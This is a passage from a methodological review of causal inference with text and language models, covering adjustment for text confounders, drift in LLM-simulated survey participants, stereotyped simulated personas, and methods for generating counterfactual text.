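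SHERBERT did best in most of the tests, but it did worse than word counts when it had less training data, and it struggled when both classes had invented posts and differed only in how many. Topic models did worst in nearly all the tests, sometimes no better than making no adjustment. Their poor results do not carry over directly to the citation study, because a topic model can easily miss one odd post in a long history, while an article's subject and methods run through the whole text. Roberts and colleagues also used a score for wording.

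In a placebo test, where the true average effect was zero, eight of the nine methods reported an effect significantly different from zero. The treatment in that test raised the chance of a good outcome by 90 percentage points in one class and lowered it by 90 in the other, so any method that weighted the classes slightly unequally would find an effect. Real effects of a gender label probably do not vary this much, so the result is less serious than it appears. The test still shows that a narrow confidence interval is little evidence that the adjustment was good.

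### Accuracy about what?

Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2021), in *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods*, went further and generated the text as well. They used a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, and adjusted its word choices so that the text depended on a hidden confounder. The true effect was 0.10. An analysis that ignored the confounder would give −0.10, an error of 0.20. The four methods they compared had these average errors, depending on how strongly the confounder affected the text:

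| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Match texts with similar topics | 0.16 to 0.20 |
| Match texts with a similar predicted chance of treatment | 0.10 to 0.17 |
| Weight texts by the predicted chance of treatment | 0.09 to 0.20 |
| Predict the confounder and correct for the prediction's known errors | 0.01 to 0.10 |

For the methods that predict the treatment, more accurate classifiers did not give better estimates. The correlation between accuracy and error was 0.11 for matching and 0.01 for weighting. For the method that predicts the confounder, it was −0.57, so more accurate models tended to have smaller errors. A model can predict the treatment better by using clues unrelated to confounding, which don't make the comparison fairer. In Weld and colleagues' gender experiment, the classifiers were predicting gender, so higher accuracy is not a reason to trust a model's estimate more.

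The correction in the last row of the table can be done by hand for the grant example, in which the model got the field right 80% of the time and the estimated penalty for women was 10 points instead of 3. It requires the researcher to know the 80% figure. The model assigned 1,300 of the 2,000 men's proposals to field X. If x of the 2,000 are really in field X, then 0.8x + 0.2(2,000 − x) = 1,300, so x is 1,500. The men assigned to field X won 500 of the men's 700 grants, and the same calculation gives 600 grants for the men who are really in field X, a success rate of 40%. For women it gives 185 grants from 500 proposals, or 37%, so the difference is the true 3-point penalty.

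The correction requires the error rate to be the same for successful and unsuccessful proposals. It also requires enough labelled cases to measure that rate, and those labels may make the text model unnecessary. Once Wood-Doughty and colleagues had about 200 cases with every variable recorded, a calculation on those cases that ignored the text did as well on average. The text model remains useful if the labels come from a different dataset, for instance because privacy rules prevent labelling the main one.

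### What agreement between methods shows

When two methods estimate the same quantity and their results differ by more than chance would explain, at least one is wrong. But matching methods discard different cases, so they may be estimating effects for different groups of posts or articles. A researcher should compare the cases each method kept before concluding that the results contradict each other.

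Agreement is harder to interpret because methods can share a mistake. All nine of Weld and colleagues' models work from the same text, so a factor missing from the text would bias all of their estimates, as the unrecorded interviews would in the grant example. Agreement is more informative when the methods are likely to make different mistakes. In the citation study, research assistants and a topic model summarized the articles in very different ways, and a gap of several citations remained after adjusting for either summary. This makes it less likely that a poor summary created the gap, but it doesn't rule out an effect of professional networks, which neither summary could include.

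Keith and colleagues recommend testing the method on data with a known effect, having people read the matched texts, and running a sensitivity analysis. Tests with simulated outcomes can reveal a bad method, but the researcher chooses the confounder, and the one in the real data may be harder to detect. Reading the texts can reveal bad matches, but only a sensitivity analysis addresses factors that are not in the text.

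### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Aradillas Fernández and colleagues used a sensitivity analysis to ask how much lost information would overturn their result. Roberts and colleagues used a method by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum to ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn theirs. In a fair comparison, each article in a matched pair is equally likely to be the one by a woman. Rosenbaum's method allows for a hidden factor that makes the odds up to Γ times higher for one article than for the other, and assumes the worst case, in which this factor is closely tied to which article gets fewer citations.

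Suppose there are 100 pairs, and the woman's article has fewer citations in 65 of them. If names made no difference and there were no hidden factor, we would expect about 50, and a result of 65 or more would occur about 0.2% of the time. With a hidden factor of strength Γ, the expected share can be as high as Γ/(1 + Γ). A Γ of 1.5 allows a share of 60%, at which 65 or more would occur about 18% of the time. The result stops being statistically significant at a Γ of about 1.3.

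Roberts and colleagues found that Γ would have to exceed 1.9, which they call a middling value, to overturn the gap in the matched articles, compared with 1.24 in the unmatched data. An odds ratio of 1.9 would arise, for example, if half of the men and about a third of the women had some advantage; for 1.24, the women's share would be 45%. The matched result is considerably more robust, but it is easy to imagine men and women differing by as much as the first example in, say, access to prominent co-authors.

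The analysis would not reveal that the matching held a mediator fixed, or that the 181 articles are unrepresentative. A finding of no effect also needs the reverse calculation, of how strong a hidden factor would have to be to conceal an effect of a given size. In the moral-judgment study, the confidence interval for the similar pairs already includes a 5-point bias against men, so no hidden factor is needed to conceal a bias of that size.

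## Does changing one detail in a prompt also change the simulated person?

The studies of Reddit posts and journal articles used texts by real people. A researcher can instead prompt a general language model to answer as someone described by a few attributes, such as a 45-year-old woman who reviews grant proposals, and run an experiment on many of these simulated people.

A real participant has an income, a past and political views before the experiment starts, and the treatment cannot change them. For a simulated person, the prompt specifies only some attributes, and the model fills in the rest after it has processed the treatment. Changing the treatment can therefore change those other attributes too.

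### Filling in what the prompt leaves out

A language model learns to predict how a text continues, and it predicts better when it accounts for the circumstances behind the text. If a character in a story pays $19 for a sandwich, the character is probably at an airport or in an expensive city, and a model that has learned this will continue the story to fit such a place, even if nobody asks where the character is.

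Lin and colleagues describe how this could spoil a test of two health-coaching programs on a simulated 30-year-old man. One program discusses exercise in technical terms and the other in general terms. To keep each conversation coherent, the model may answer the technical coach as a serious athlete would, and the other coach as a less active man would. If the simulated man prefers the second coach, that coach may be better, or the model may have simulated someone easier to please. Lin and colleagues call this change in the person's unstated traits user drift. This drift is hard to spot because the answers need not mention the traits that changed.

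### Simulated shoppers and real ones

Prices are useful for studying this problem because researchers can also set them at random for real people. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, chose 40 grocery and household products and 11 prices for each, from zero to twice the regular price. They asked GPT-4o-mini to fill in blanks in a description of a shopping trip. When the price in the prompt was higher, the model also gave a higher price for the shopper's last purchase of the product, a higher price for a competing brand and a later expiry date. These details may well vary together in real shops, but in an experiment that sets today's price at random, that price cannot affect what the shopper paid last time.

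Gui and Toubia then asked the model whether the shopper would buy the product, 50 times for each product at each price. They put the same questions to 991 Americans, showing each person all 40 products at random prices. The real people bought less as prices rose. The simulated shoppers bought more as prices rose from a low level, then less as they rose further, so their demand curve was an inverted U. The curve kept this shape when the researchers left out the price of zero.

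The imagined prices could explain the rising part of the curve. If a low price makes the model simulate a shopper choosing between a cheap competing brand and a product close to its expiry date, that shopper sees less of a bargain than a real one would. A shop owner who relied on the simulation would conclude that raising a very low price increases sales.

### Ambiguous prompts

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to the prompt. They call a prompting strategy s ambiguous if it produces the same prompt, s(q₁) = s(q₂), for two questions q₁ and q₂ with different correct answers. "The product is priced at $5. Do you buy it?" could be a question about how likely customers are to buy when a shop happens to charge $5, P(Y | A = a), or how likely they would be to buy if an experimenter set the price to $5, P(Y | do(A = a)).

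No model, however advanced, can therefore answer both questions correctly, because it receives the same prompt for each. This result does not show which question a model will get wrong. A model that treated every such prompt as an experiment would meet an experimenter's needs. Gui and Toubia expect models trained mostly on observational data to do the opposite, and their demand curves support this for GPT-4o-mini.

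A longer prompt can be more ambiguous. In one example, a customer has just read an article about sugar and health, and sees regular Coke with its sugar content, a price of $4.99 and a soda tax. The prompt does not indicate whether the researcher set the price, the article or the sugar label.

In the grant example, "A woman has applied for a grant. Will she get it?" could likewise be read as a question about the success rate of the women who apply, which is 22%, or about the rate if every proposal carried a woman's name, which is 27%.

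### Details that help and then harm

One remedy is to state more details in the prompt, so that the model has less to fill in. Gui and Toubia generated 500 simulated shoppers for each product, gave each one an age, income, occupation and other demographic details, and kept these the same at every price. The demand curve became more realistic, but the problem did not go away.

In an example with Coca-Cola, they then also fixed the price of a competing brand, at $8.26. The simulated shoppers now bought Coca-Cola if it cost $8.26 or less, and did not buy it if it cost more. Real demand would fall more gradually as the price rose, because some shoppers never look at the other brand and others care about more than the price. Mentioning the competing price had made it far too important. Psychologists call this focalism, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever a question draws attention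 to.

Adding a detail to a prompt differs from an ordinary statistical adjustment because the detail is present when the model produces its answer and can change it. A researcher who adjusts survey data for income does so after the respondents have answered, so the adjustment cannot change their answers.

In another test, Gui and Toubia described simulated shoppers using real people's survey answers, and added details in twelve stages. They measured the average error, meaning the average distance between the simulated and the human probability of buying, over all products and prices:

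| Details in the prompt | Average error |
|---|---|
| 14 demographic details | 0.225 |
| The same, plus how readily the person spends money | 0.097 |
| 18 details, now including impatience and risk aversion | 0.141 |
| 25 details, now including numeracy and environmental attitudes | 0.203 |
| 30 details, now including personality | 0.193 |

Adding one relevant detail to the prompt cut the error by more than half, but adding more details undid most of the gain. Gui and Toubia suggest that focalism is the reason. However, they added the details in only one order, so the number of details may matter less than which ones they are. For example, a shopper's score for environmental attitudes is probably a poor predictor of whether they buy crisps, but the model may still use it.

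### Telling the model that the price was random

Gui and Toubia prefer to remove the ambiguity by describing the experiment to the model. Researchers normally hide an experiment's design from human participants, who might otherwise try to give the answers the researchers want. Many do the same with simulated people and show the model one condition per prompt. Gui and Toubia's prompt instead tells the model that the price was drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer sees one price and does not know it was drawn at random.

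This prompt reduced the error for every GPT model they tried, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the human answers for three groups of products and tested it on a fourth group. The average errors were:

| | Question hides the design | Question reveals the design |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Fine-tuned with prompts that hide the design | 0.134 | 0.128 |
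| Fine-tuned with prompts that reveal the design | 0.130 | 0.113 |

The original model with the usual prompt did worse than predicting 50% for every product, which could never be wrong by more than 0.5. Revealing the design cut the error by about a quarter without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on human answers reduced it much more, and revealing the design still helped a little afterwards.

Revealing the design helped more when the training data were mixed. Gui and Toubia added 10,000 records of Amazon purchases, which are misleading about demand because they leave out people who decided not to buy. With prompts that hid the design throughout, the error rose from 0.134 to 0.233. When the questions revealed the design, the same fine-tuned model had an error of 0.126. The description of the experiment seems to have led the model to use the relevant part of what it had learned.

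It isn't clear which part of the new prompt helped. The old prompt tells the model to be a customer, while the new one tells it to be an expert who predicts what a customer will do. The new prompt also gives the range of prices, which reveals roughly what the product normally costs. A fairer test of the explanation would change only the sentence about randomization.

A lower average error also does not guarantee a better estimate of an effect. If simulated demand is 5 points too low at a low price and 5 points too high at a high price, the average error is 5 points but the effect of the price is wrong by 10. More generally, small errors can badly bias an estimate if they vary with the factor under study (*This human study did not involve human subjects*, 2026). In a study by Li and Ji of eleven interventions and 59,508 participants, prompt changes that made simulated answers more realistic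 did not reliably make the estimated effects more accurate (cited in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, 2026).

### A population that moves with the treatment

Lin and colleagues express drift as a difference between two averages. Let L be the traits that the prompt states, U the traits it leaves out, and a the treatment. In an experiment with real people, the average outcome under the treatment a is

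E[Y(a) | L] = Σᵤ E[Y | A = a, U = u, L] × P(U = u | L).

The sum runs over every kind of person u who fits the description L. (Lin and colleagues write it as an integral.) The first factor is how such a person responds to the treatment, and the second is how common such people are. For a simulated experiment, the formula is

E[Y | A = a, L] = Σᵤ E[Y | A = a, U = u, L] × P(U = u | A = a, L).

The formulas differ only in the last factor, the mix of people, which depends on the treatment in the second formula but not in the first.

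To see how much this can matter, suppose that half of all 30-year-old men are athletes, and that athletes are harder to please:

| | Athletes satisfied | Others satisfied | Athletes among the simulated men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical coach | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| General coach | 40% | 70% | 20% |

Among each kind of man, the technical coach satisfies 10 percentage points more than the general coach does. In an experiment with real men, 65% would be satisfied with the technical coach and 55% with the general one. In the simulation, the figures are 56% and 64%, so drift has changed the result by 18 points and made the better coach appear 8 points worse. If athletes were easier to please than other men, by the same margin, the same drift would turn the 10-point advantage into one of 28 points. Knowing that drift has occurred is therefore not enough to tell whether the estimate is too high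 or too low.

### Detecting drift

The simulated person's unstated traits are not recorded anywhere, but the researcher can ask about them. After the treatment, the researcher asks about a trait the treatment could not have changed, such as race or birthplace. Epidemiologists call such a trait a negative control outcome. If the answers differ between the conditions, the simulated population has changed.

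Lin and colleagues measure the difference with the total variation distance, which for a negative control outcome Z is

TVD = ½ Σ_z | P(Z = z | A = 1, L) − P(Z = z | A = 0, L) |.

The distance is 0 when the answers have the same distribution in both conditions, and 1 when no answer occurs in both. If the researcher with the two coaches asked the simulated men whether they had been athletes before the coaching began, 80% would say yes in one condition and 20% in the other, so the distance would be 0.6.

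Chance alone also produces some distance. For a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, this distance averages about 0.10 with 30 answers per condition and about 0.25 with 5. A small distance therefore does not necessarily indicate drift.

A good negative control outcome also has to be related to the traits that drift. Asking the simulated men for their citizenship would reveal nothing about athletes. But a question too closely related to the treatment can also fail, because the treatment may change a real person's answer too.

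Lin and colleagues looked for drift in three experiments. In the first, they based the simulated people on the ages and sexes of real respondents from OpinionQA, a dataset of American opinion polls. Each simulated person read a statement arguing either that border security should be a top concern or that enforcement matters less than reform, and then rated how much of a priority reducing illegal immigration should be. The negative control outcomes were citizenship, race, political party, ideology and views on five other issues, such as gun violence and climate change.

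In the other two experiments, the simulated person talked about a book or a film with a recommendation program, which was instructed to be positive about the title in one condition and negative in the other. The outcome was how likely the person was to read the book or watch the film. A question about whether the person had already heard of the title replaced the views on other issues.

The experiments used six models, including Gemma-4-31B and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. For most models, they used 100 simulated people and 30 trials for each. Before any adjustment, negative control outcomes differed substantially between conditions across models and datasets, although the two smallest models showed little difference in the film experiment.

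Some negative control outcomes are better than others. A statement about border security can't change a real person's race, but it might change how important they consider terrorism, at least for a few minutes. Part of the distance in the survey could therefore reflect a change that would also happen in real people. Gemini 3 Flash's distances are the least reliable because it had only 10 simulated people, with 5 trials each.

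### Adjusting until the drift shrinks

To reduce the drift, Lin and colleagues add details to the prompt in small batches and check the result each time:

1. Run both conditions for every simulated person, and record the outcome and the negative control outcomes.
2. Calculate the average total variation distance, and stop if it is below a chosen threshold.
3. Otherwise, ask the simulated people in both conditions about further traits, such as income.
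4. For each person, pick one of the answers at random from the two conditions combined, add it to the description used in both, and start again.

Step 4 draws on both conditions so that neither one alone determines what the person is like. In the coach example, on average half of the simulated men would become athletes, and those men would be athletes with either coach.

Lin and colleagues first added region, income, education, marital status and religion, then 20 questions chosen for their relevance to the experiment, such as whether the person works in an industry that employs many immigrants. In the survey, the distance fell over the whole procedure, but for several models it rose while the researchers were adding the first four details. It began to fall once they added religion, and fell further with the targeted questions. Most researchers describe simulated people by a few standard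 demographic details, so their simulations may have the same problem.

The procedure didn't work for every model. The distance for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, barely changed in the book and film experiments. The model also refused to answer often, which can hide drift because two sets of refusals look alike.

Lin and colleagues suspect that more capable models drift more because they are better at inferring context. The evidence is mixed. The two models that drifted least in the film experiment were also the worst at recalling the traits in their own descriptions, but one of them, the small Gemma-3-4B, drifted most in the survey.

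As Lin and colleagues added details to the prompts, the estimated effects changed at first and then settled down. This suggests that drift had been distorting the estimates, but an estimate can settle on a wrong value. They did not run the same experiments on people, so they could not check whether the added details brought the estimates closer to the effects in people. Adding details can also shift the whole simulated population away from the one the researcher wanted, even if the simulated people in the two conditions match.

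### People fill in blanks too

Changing one detail of an imaginary case can also change what human participants assume about the rest of it. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied an experiment in which respondents read about a country developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. Calling it a democracy made respondents more likely to believe that it was European, wealthy and allied with the United States.

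They propose a "realistic Bayesian" model, in which people know roughly which things go together in the world and revise their beliefs accordingly. The model predicts that the same factors will distort the survey experiment and a study of real countries. Lin and colleagues predict much the same for language models. But in a simulation, the respondent can change along with the country, whereas a human respondent who changes their mind about the country is still the same person.

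Dafoe and colleagues tested three remedies on human respondents. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract did not help. Stating more details corrected beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not about others. A story in which chance decided the detail being varied, which they call an embedded natural experiment, worked best. In an experiment on childcare benefits, for example, respondents read that their employer had held a lottery for subsidized childcare and that they had won or lost. Telling a language model that the price was random is the equivalent for simulations, except that Gui and Toubia's simulated customer does not know about the randomization, whereas the respondents know about the lottery.

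### Changing the name on a file

Suppose a model simulates a grant reviewer, and the prompt says only that a woman has applied. The model may fill in a proposal from field Y, and perhaps a reviewer from that field too. Both are errors if the question is how the applicant's name affects reviewers, because changing the name on a real proposal doesn't change its content or who reviews it.

A real reviewer may infer other things from an applicant's name, such as age. These inferences are part of the name's effect on reviewers, so a simulation without them would be less accurate. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2015), in *Confounding in Survey Experiments*, distinguish the effect of describing someone as African-American from the effect of believing that the person is African-American while other beliefs stay the same. A researcher has to keep the changes in other beliefs to estimate the first effect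 and remove them to estimate the second.

Both remedies also suit this case. The researcher can include the whole proposal in the prompt, which leaves the model less to fill in. They can also say that someone assigned the name at random and that the reviewer doesn't know this, which is true of experiments such as the one with fictitious résumés. The model should then predict the reviewer's decision, as in Gui and Toubia's prompt, rather than play the reviewer, because a simulated reviewer given this information would know that the name is fake.

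As negative control outcomes, the researcher can ask about the reviewer's own age, field and employer, or about any part of the proposal missing from the prompt. None of these should change when the name changes.

However, *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) warns that a model may miss how the treatment works if the prompt omits the experimental design, and may attach too much importance to the experiment itself if the prompt includes it. The second risk seems greater for race and gender than for the price of soap. A prompt about randomly assigned names resembles a description of a discrimination study, so the model may predict equal treatment because it has learned that people should treat applicants equally.

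### Changing the person

Changing the simulated person's gender or race can also change everything else the model fills in about them. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 each write 50 profiles of people per group, giving only a gender, race or age group.

Cohere's Command R+ made 70% of the simulated men conservative, compared with 18% of the women. GPT-4o-mini made 54% of the men teachers and 24% software engineers, while 44% of the women were environmental scientists and 4% were teachers. The total variation distance between the men's and women's occupation distributions is 0.74. GPT-4o-mini also described 14% of the men as lower-class, compared with 4% of the women. It made 64% of Black people community organizers and 92% of Asian people software engineers.

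The consequences depend on which effect the researcher wants. Suppose someone asks simulated men and women whether they support a tax cut, and conservatives support it 80% of the time and everyone else 30%, regardless of gender. With Command R+'s proportions of conservatives among men and women, 65% of men and 39% of women would support it. The 26-point difference comes entirely from politics, so the direct effect of gender with politics held fixed is zero.

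If gender influences people's politics, the total effect may include the difference in politics, but the simulation has to get the size of that difference right. Suppose that in reality 40% of men and 34% of women are conservative, and gender is the only reason for the difference. Support would then be 50% among men and 47% among women, a total effect of 3 points. The simulation would be wrong by 26 points about the direct effect and 23 points about the total effect.

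The simulated person can also depend on whether the prompt states an attribute with a label or suggests it with a name. When Wang and colleagues gave Command R+ only a man's or a woman's name, it made 24.6% of the men and 4.4% of the women conservative, a much smaller difference than with an explicit label. When GPT-4o-mini was told that a person was White, it always made the person Christian. When it received only a name meant to suggest a White person, it made the person Jewish 80% of the time, probably because of the particular names used.

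*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways of conveying a user's gender, race or age to seven models. The models answered questions from these users and did not imitate them, so the results concern the models' own output. When the user stated the attribute directly, the answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of the 24 combinations of task and attribute tested. When a name in the model's background instructions conveyed it, they differed in only one. Earlier conversations written by real people, the most natural signal, produced differences in nine.

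Weeber and colleagues suggest that direct statements may have such a large effect because models treat them as a request to take the attribute into account. The names they used belonged to people with the relevant attribute at least 90% of the time (except for non-binary people), so the names were probably informative enough. The simulated Coca-Cola shoppers made a similar mistake when the prompt mentioned the competing price. Gender may therefore influence a simulated person described as "a woman" more than it influences real women.

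### What remains when nobody can randomize the attribute

Gui and Toubia's remedy relies on an experiment that someone could run. A shop can set a price at random, but nobody can assign a person's race at random, so a prompt saying that race was randomly assigned doesn't describe a real event. The claim may have no effect on the model's output, or the output may reflect a strange world in which race can be assigned. Either way, the prompt is still ambiguous because it doesn't specify which parts of the person's life would have been different.

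The researcher can instead ask about the effect of a perceived attribute. For instance, the prompt could say that a clerk mistakenly typed "Mr" instead of "Ms" on an application form, and ask what the reader would decide. In this embedded natural experiment, the applicant stays the same and only the reader's belief about the applicant's gender changes. This approach seems promising for decisions based on a file, but researchers would need to check it with negative control outcomes and, where possible, against the decisions of human readers. It would not help with the tax question, because a mistake on a form doesn't change anyone's political views.

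Stating more details in the prompt works for estimating a direct effect, within limits. If Lin and colleagues' procedure were applied to GPT-4o-mini's profiles, about 29% of both the simulated men and the simulated women would become teachers, and 22% environmental scientists. The men and women would be comparable, but they would not resemble any real population. It would be better to take the details from records of real people, as Gui and Toubia did in their twelve-stage test, and to include only those likely to matter, because the model may overemphasize the details it is given.

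Negative control outcomes are harder to choose when the detail changed in the prompt is a personal attribute than when it is a price. A difference in occupation between simulated men and women may be correct, since gender influences careers. Parents' education or place of birth would be better choices, because neither depends much on whether a child is a boy or a girl. There are few safe choices for race. Parents' education differs between racial groups for historical reasons, and critics of causal claims about race dispute whether that difference is part of the effect of race.

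The two remedies are unsuitable for estimating a total effect because they keep the unstated traits the same, while a total effect includes the changes that the attribute causes in those traits. A model's stereotypes are a poor guide to the size of those changes, as the environmental scientists show. The researcher would have to get realistic incomes, occupations and political views for each group from other data, and remove any differences that the attribute did not cause before giving them to the model. The researcher would then have done most of the causal inference, and the model would only have to predict how each kind of person responds.

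## How should the altered text be produced?

Whichever effect a researcher wants to estimate, they need a second version of each case. In a table, this means changing one value, but a change to a passage of text usually alters several things at once. The common methods differ in what they hold fixed and in what else can slip:

| Method | Held fixed | What can slip |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a metadata field, such as a gender label | Every word of the text | The text may contradict the new label |
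| Swap names and pronouns | All the other words | The new name may suggest a different age or class, and other signs of gender remain |
| Have a language model rewrite the passage | Whatever the instructions list | Spelling, tone, length and facts |
| Change the text's internal representation | The rest of the representation, approximately | Job titles, subject matter, places and numbers |
| Regenerate the text with the same random numbers | Everything before the edit, and the random numbers | Everything after the edit |

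### Swapping labels and words

Editing only a label changes the text the least. But if a Reddit comment mentions "my husband" and the label changes from "female" to "male", the author now appears to be a man with a husband. The model may have seen few such comments, so the change in its prediction may reflect more than the change in the label.

A program can swap names and pronouns using a word list, but it needs some grammar to decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his". Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Intervention Lens* that these swaps may not be enough, because texts also convey gender in subtler ways. A biography with a new name and pronouns may still read like a typical biography of a woman.

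### How much does harmless rewording matter?

Even a perfect swap changes some words, and language models can respond to changes that have nothing to do with gender. *Compared to What?* measures this by comparing each swap with a harmless paraphrase of the same size:

1. Swap the gender words in a prompt and calculate the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that changed.
2. Have another language model paraphrase the original prompt, keeping its meaning and changing about the same share of tokens.
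3. Test whether the swap moves the answers more than the paraphrase does.

The researchers tried this on 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. Swapping the gender changed a small DeepSeek model's answer 14.9% of the time, and paraphrasing changed it 14.1% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For a larger model the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a difference less likely to be due to chance. Matching the size of the edits is important because larger paraphrases can change more answers. On one question about whether patients could look after themselves at home, answers changed 6% of the time when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when it altered 60%.

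They also repeated an earlier study in which two Llama models answered three questions about each of 100 patients. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, or added uncertain phrases or expressive language. Only 5 of 120 statistical tests showed a larger effect than paraphrasing, all for expressive language and the smaller model. But the method can detect a large effect. When they swapped the gender and asked whether the patient was male, the two models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time.

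Counting changed answers can also hide an effect, because the count ignores the direction of each change and misses shifts in probability that don't change the answer. Suppose changing men to women in 100 files changes 15 decisions. If 8 go from yes to no and 7 from no to yes, the average effect is 1 percentage point. If all 15 go from yes to no, it is 15 points. In a test on 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, changing the subject from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 38%. But the models' probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, so the larger model changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than it did after a paraphrase. A researcher who wants an average effect should therefore compare signed changes in probability.

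A swap that changes the model's output no more than a paraphrase does may still have an effect. Some paraphrases change the meaning slightly, which makes the comparison too strict, and 100 patients are too few to reveal a small effect. The researchers also tested 70 scenarios about decisions that affect people's lives. Describing the person as Black instead of white moved one model's log-odds by as much as 1.00, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 73%, but they could not distinguish any of the 14 demographic effects they tested from the effect of paraphrasing. That result leaves open whether the model discriminates.

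### Having a language model rewrite the passage

Some attributes, such as a "feminine" writing style, run through the whole text, so swapping words from a list isn't enough to change them. A researcher can ask a language model to change only the style, but the model often changes other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o corrected spelling mistakes without being asked.

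One test used a reward model to score film reviews and measured the effect of an attribute that should not change the score: whether the review starts with a vowel. Spelling mistakes were added only to reviews that start with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the spelling, and the new version scored −5.6. Subtracting the second score from the first gives −2.0, which makes starting with a vowel appear to lower the score.

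Their remedy is to rewrite the text a second time. GPT-4o changed the rewritten review back to start with a vowel, and this third version also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero, because both have corrected spelling. Over the whole dataset, the estimate from a single rewrite became more negative as the researchers added more mistakes, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

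The method gives the right average effect if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and affect the score by the same amount whether or not the text has the attribute. The first assumption is doubtful for gender. If a language model makes a proposal more technical when it imitates a man and warmer when it imitates a woman, those changes don't cancel out, and the estimate includes their effects.

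Researchers can also check each rewrite. In *VoirDire* (2026), a language model rewrites texts and is told, among other things, to keep every fact, number and name. The researchers accept a pair only if it meets limits on measures such as length and word overlap. Such checks catch a missing sentence more easily than a change of tone. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), which uses a language model to make prompts more or less polite, acknowledges that changing one aspect of a text can change others.

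### Predicting outcomes for rewritten texts

A rewritten Reddit post has no recorded votes, so researchers have to predict them to estimate how the rewrite affects votes. Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024) propose a method for this, CausalDANN, in *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*. A language model rewrites each post, for example to make it angrier. A second model, trained on the original posts and their recorded outcomes, then predicts an outcome for both versions.

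The second model may predict badly for rewritten posts because they are unlike the ones it learned from. CausalDANN therefore adds a classifier that learns to tell original posts from rewritten ones, and trains the representation to make the classifier fail. The representation minimizes

L = L(outcome) − λ × L(domain),

where L(outcome) is the error in predicting outcomes, L(domain) is the classifier's error, and λ sets the balance between them. This pushes the model to rely on features that both kinds of post share. But anger is itself a difference between the two kinds, so a large λ could remove it from the representation and shrink the estimated effect.

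Guo and colleagues tested the method three times with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true effects. Only the test on anger used rewritten texts. The other two compared existing texts. The average errors were:

| Comparison | Ordinary predictor | CausalDANN | Method that also had outcomes for the altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative Amazon reviews | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Top-ranked and random comments on a Reddit post | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
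| Angrier and original Reddit posts | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

CausalDANN did at least as well as the ordinary predictor in each test, but any gap between them was no larger than the variation between runs. An error of 0.05 is 5 percentage points, which is more than the 3-point penalty in the grant example. Weighting posts by the estimated probability of treatment did far worse. In the anger test, the classifier could identify the angry posts almost perfectly, so the overlap problem arose again and the error was about 155, even though no real effect could exceed 1.

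For the anger test, the researchers also had the language model rephrase the original posts without making them angrier, so both versions had been rewritten. They concede that adding anger may also have made the posts more toxic. The outcomes were a language model's verdicts on who was at fault, so the test doesn't show that the method would predict human verdicts.

### Changing the internal representation

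A researcher can alter a text without choosing new words by editing the numbers that represent it. Avitan and colleagues converted short biographies into lists of numbers and shifted the lists for men until their average and spread matched those for women. Another model then turned the shifted lists back into text. Raters identified 86% of the altered men's biographies as being about women, up from 10%. For women's biographies altered to match men's, the share identified as being about men rose from 3% to 82%.

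The edits changed more than gender. In men's biographies, "Dr." often became "Ms". Women's biographies gained words such as "developer" and "managers" when they became men's. A Florida lawyer named Barry Wax became "Ms. Wax", whose practice included family law, although the original did not mention any area of law. Turning numbers back into text also introduced paraphrases and sometimes changed places or figures, so the researchers compared the altered biographies with ones converted to numbers and back without shifting the numbers.

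The side effects arise because men's and women's biographies differ in more than pronouns, and matching the averages changes everything that differs. Replacing "Dr." with "Ms" is a mistake when estimating how employers react to an applicant's perceived gender, because it also removes a qualification.

### Reusing the random numbers

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token and then drawing one at random. If a researcher changes a name halfway through a text and lets the model continue, the new ending differs partly because of the name and partly because of new random draws. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, remove the second difference. They give each token t a random number u(t) from the Gumbel distribution and choose the token with the largest value of

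log p(t) + u(t),

where p(t) is its probability. This produces each token as often as ordinary sampling does. After changing the name, they run the model again with the same random numbers.

Suppose token A has a probability of 60% and token B 40%, and the model chooses A. The researcher then changes a name earlier in the text, which lowers A's probability to 50%. The model will choose A again 50% of the time if it samples with new random numbers, but 83% of the time (0.5/0.6) if it reuses the original ones, so reusing them keeps the new text closer to the original.

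The 83% depends on the method of sampling. A program could instead draw one number between 0 and 1 for both texts, and choose A if the number is below 0.6 in the original text, or above 0.5 in the altered one. The probabilities are unchanged, but when the original text has A, the altered text now keeps it only 17% of the time. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, stress that no amount of output can show which method is right, so the researcher has to choose one. The choice affects claims about what one particular text would have been, but not the average over many texts, which depends only on the probabilities.

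Reusing the random numbers also does not reduce sensitivity to wording. In *Compared to What?*, 14 of 24 comparisons showed a larger change than repeated sampling from the same prompt would produce, but 12 of those 14 changes were no larger than those from paraphrasing.

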